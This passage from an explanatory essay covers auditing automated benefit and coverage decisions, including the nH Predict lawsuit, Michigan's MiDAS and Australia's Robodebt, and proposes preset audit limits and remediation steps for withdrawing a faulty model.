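Office B has the same refusals as the benefits office's model. Its overturn rate is high because people with a good case are much more likely to appeal than people without one. Nobody could distinguish the three offices by looking at their appeals, even though Office A makes few mistakes and corrects them all, while Office C wrongly refuses half the people it turns down.

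The number of appeals is also a poor guide, because it may fall when the model improves or when the appeal form becomes harder to fill in. Some people can't appeal at all, such as WISeR patients who go without the refused treatment. A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, since the applicant may have sent a missing document with the appeal.

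Appeals are still useful for finding patterns in the errors. If half the successful ones come from people who are paid in cash, the office knows to check its decisions about that group. But it needs a random audit to find out how often its decisions are wrong.

The office could draw 600 of the model's 44,000 refusals at random and have two officials decide each one without seeing the earlier decision. This would cost $30,000, plus a little more for a third official to settle disagreements. If 82 of the 600 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 13.7%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, or about 4,800 to 7,200 wrongful refusals a year. Unlike a test with planted cases, the audit checks decisions that real applicants received.

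### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, saying that the company cut off care using nH Predict, naviHealth's algorithm for predicting patients' care needs. The complaint alleges a "90% error rate", based on how often denials were overturned, and says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*.

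The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it can't show how often denials were wrong overall. Jude Odu, who founded a health technology company, told Paul in *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions* that the figure means "the AI is not doing a good job". He may be right, but if 0.2% of 100,000 denials were appealed and 90% of those appeals succeeded, the insurer would have reversed 180 denials. The 99,800 denials that weren't appealed could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

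UnitedHealth says nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. A spokesperson called it "a guide" that helps families and care providers plan, and said the lawsuit "has no merit", as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth Group denied the main allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

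The plaintiffs may not need the 90% figure to win. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed. UnitedHealthcare's documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their insurance claims. The remaining dispute is about whether the company kept that promise, which it could have broken even if the algorithm was usually right.

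On 9 March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected from it, and whether it was designed to replace doctors' judgement. The company can withhold the source code, data and rules (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The disclosed documents could help settle who made the decisions, but without the rules, outsiders may find it harder to learn why the algorithm made a particular prediction.

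The plaintiffs also want compensation for overpaying. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members wouldn't have paid as much for their insurance if they had known an algorithm would replace the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. On 1 September the court let it add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

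Neither step settled whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. By then, patients who left a nursing facility in 2022 will have waited at least five years for a trial. The court has since moved some deadlines, and Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

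### Michigan's MiDAS

The governments of Michigan and Australia both kept using faulty systems for a long time. Neither system used a language model. Michigan's matched records and applied fixed rules, and Australia's relied on simple arithmetic.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency wanted to replace old computers, process claims with fewer staff and catch more fraud, and it cut about a third of its workforce. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If nobody answered within ten days, MiDAS could find that the claimant had committed fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

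An early review of about 22,000 findings the computer made alone found that 93% were wrong. A larger review of about 40,000 found that 85% were wrong. Among roughly 22,600 findings in which a person took some part, 44% were wrong. The human involvement may have helped, or those cases may have been easier, but thousands of people were still falsely accused in them.

The agency had little financial reason to doubt the results, because the fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million within a few years. In 2015 claimants and their lawyers sued in federal court and complained to the US Department of Labor. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August, but did not finish reviewing the old cases until 2017.

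Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. By then some of the people it had accused had gone bankrupt.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government expected Robodebt, an automated scheme that began in 2015 and expanded in 2016, to save well over A$1 billion by recovering welfare overpayments. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, and the scheme could start that many in a week.

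Welfare payments depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals. Robodebt often divided the total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income each fortnight. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claim benefits while out of work for the other half. The average would be A$500 a fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. Anyone who couldn't find old payslips to disprove this could be billed for money they didn't owe.

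Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way didn't fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averages alone couldn't prove a debt, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. A government appeal against his decisions would have led to a public ruling by a higher court, but the government didn't appeal and continued to issue debts.

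The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful. A judge later found that the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

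The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found that the scheme had cost more than it saved, even before that second settlement. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt demands.

Both systems used rules that someone could check by hand, yet stopping them still took years. A language model's errors may be harder to trace, so an office that uses one has even more reason to decide in advance when it will stop using the model.

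### A procedure for withdrawal

The office should set its limits before launch, when nobody depends on the savings yet. It could base one limit on the officials' own error rate, as 7.3% of their refusals are wrong (3,000 of 41,000). At that rate, a random audit of 600 reviewed refusals would find about 44 errors. The office could agree to stop the model from refusing anyone if an audit finds 59 or more.

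If the model and its reviewers were as error-prone as the officials, the audit would have about a 1% chance of reaching that limit by accident. If the reviewers caught only 20% of the model's wrongful refusals, the audit would find about 67 errors on average and reach the limit nearly nine times in ten. A failed obvious case should have its own limit, and officials should take over all cases of that kind the same day. Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the savings should have the power to enforce these limits.

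The office also needs to retest the model after every update, including changes to its instructions. The office's contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available during the test. The office can then repeat its original $5,000 test on the new version and read the cases where the decision changed, even if the overall accuracy is the same.

An office can withdraw a model only if someone can take over its work. If the office needs 31 officials to do this but has kept only its six reviewers, they can decide about 370 of the 1,900 applications that arrive each week. After three months, about 20,000 people would be waiting, and the manager would be under pressure to switch the model back on.

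A partial withdrawal is easier to prepare for. The model could continue to approve applications while about 14 officials decided the rest from scratch. The office could keep eight trained officials in other jobs and have them decide some files each month to stay in practice. If an audit also found too many wrongful approvals, the office would need all 31.

Stopping the model doesn't help people it has already refused. If the office discovers that the model refuses everyone who is paid in cash, it should use its saved files to find all of those applicants, including the ones who never appealed. Having officials decide a year's cases again would cost $25,000, and the approximately 570 eligible applicants they approved would receive $1.14 million that the office already owed them.

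The office should also pay interest and compensate people for costs such as late rent. It should correct any record it has shared with other agencies, so that a wrongful refusal doesn't count against someone elsewhere. If officials refuse someone again, they should give that person written reasons and a new chance to appeal. Ela shouldn't have to apply again, or prove that the model was wrong, to get her $2,000.
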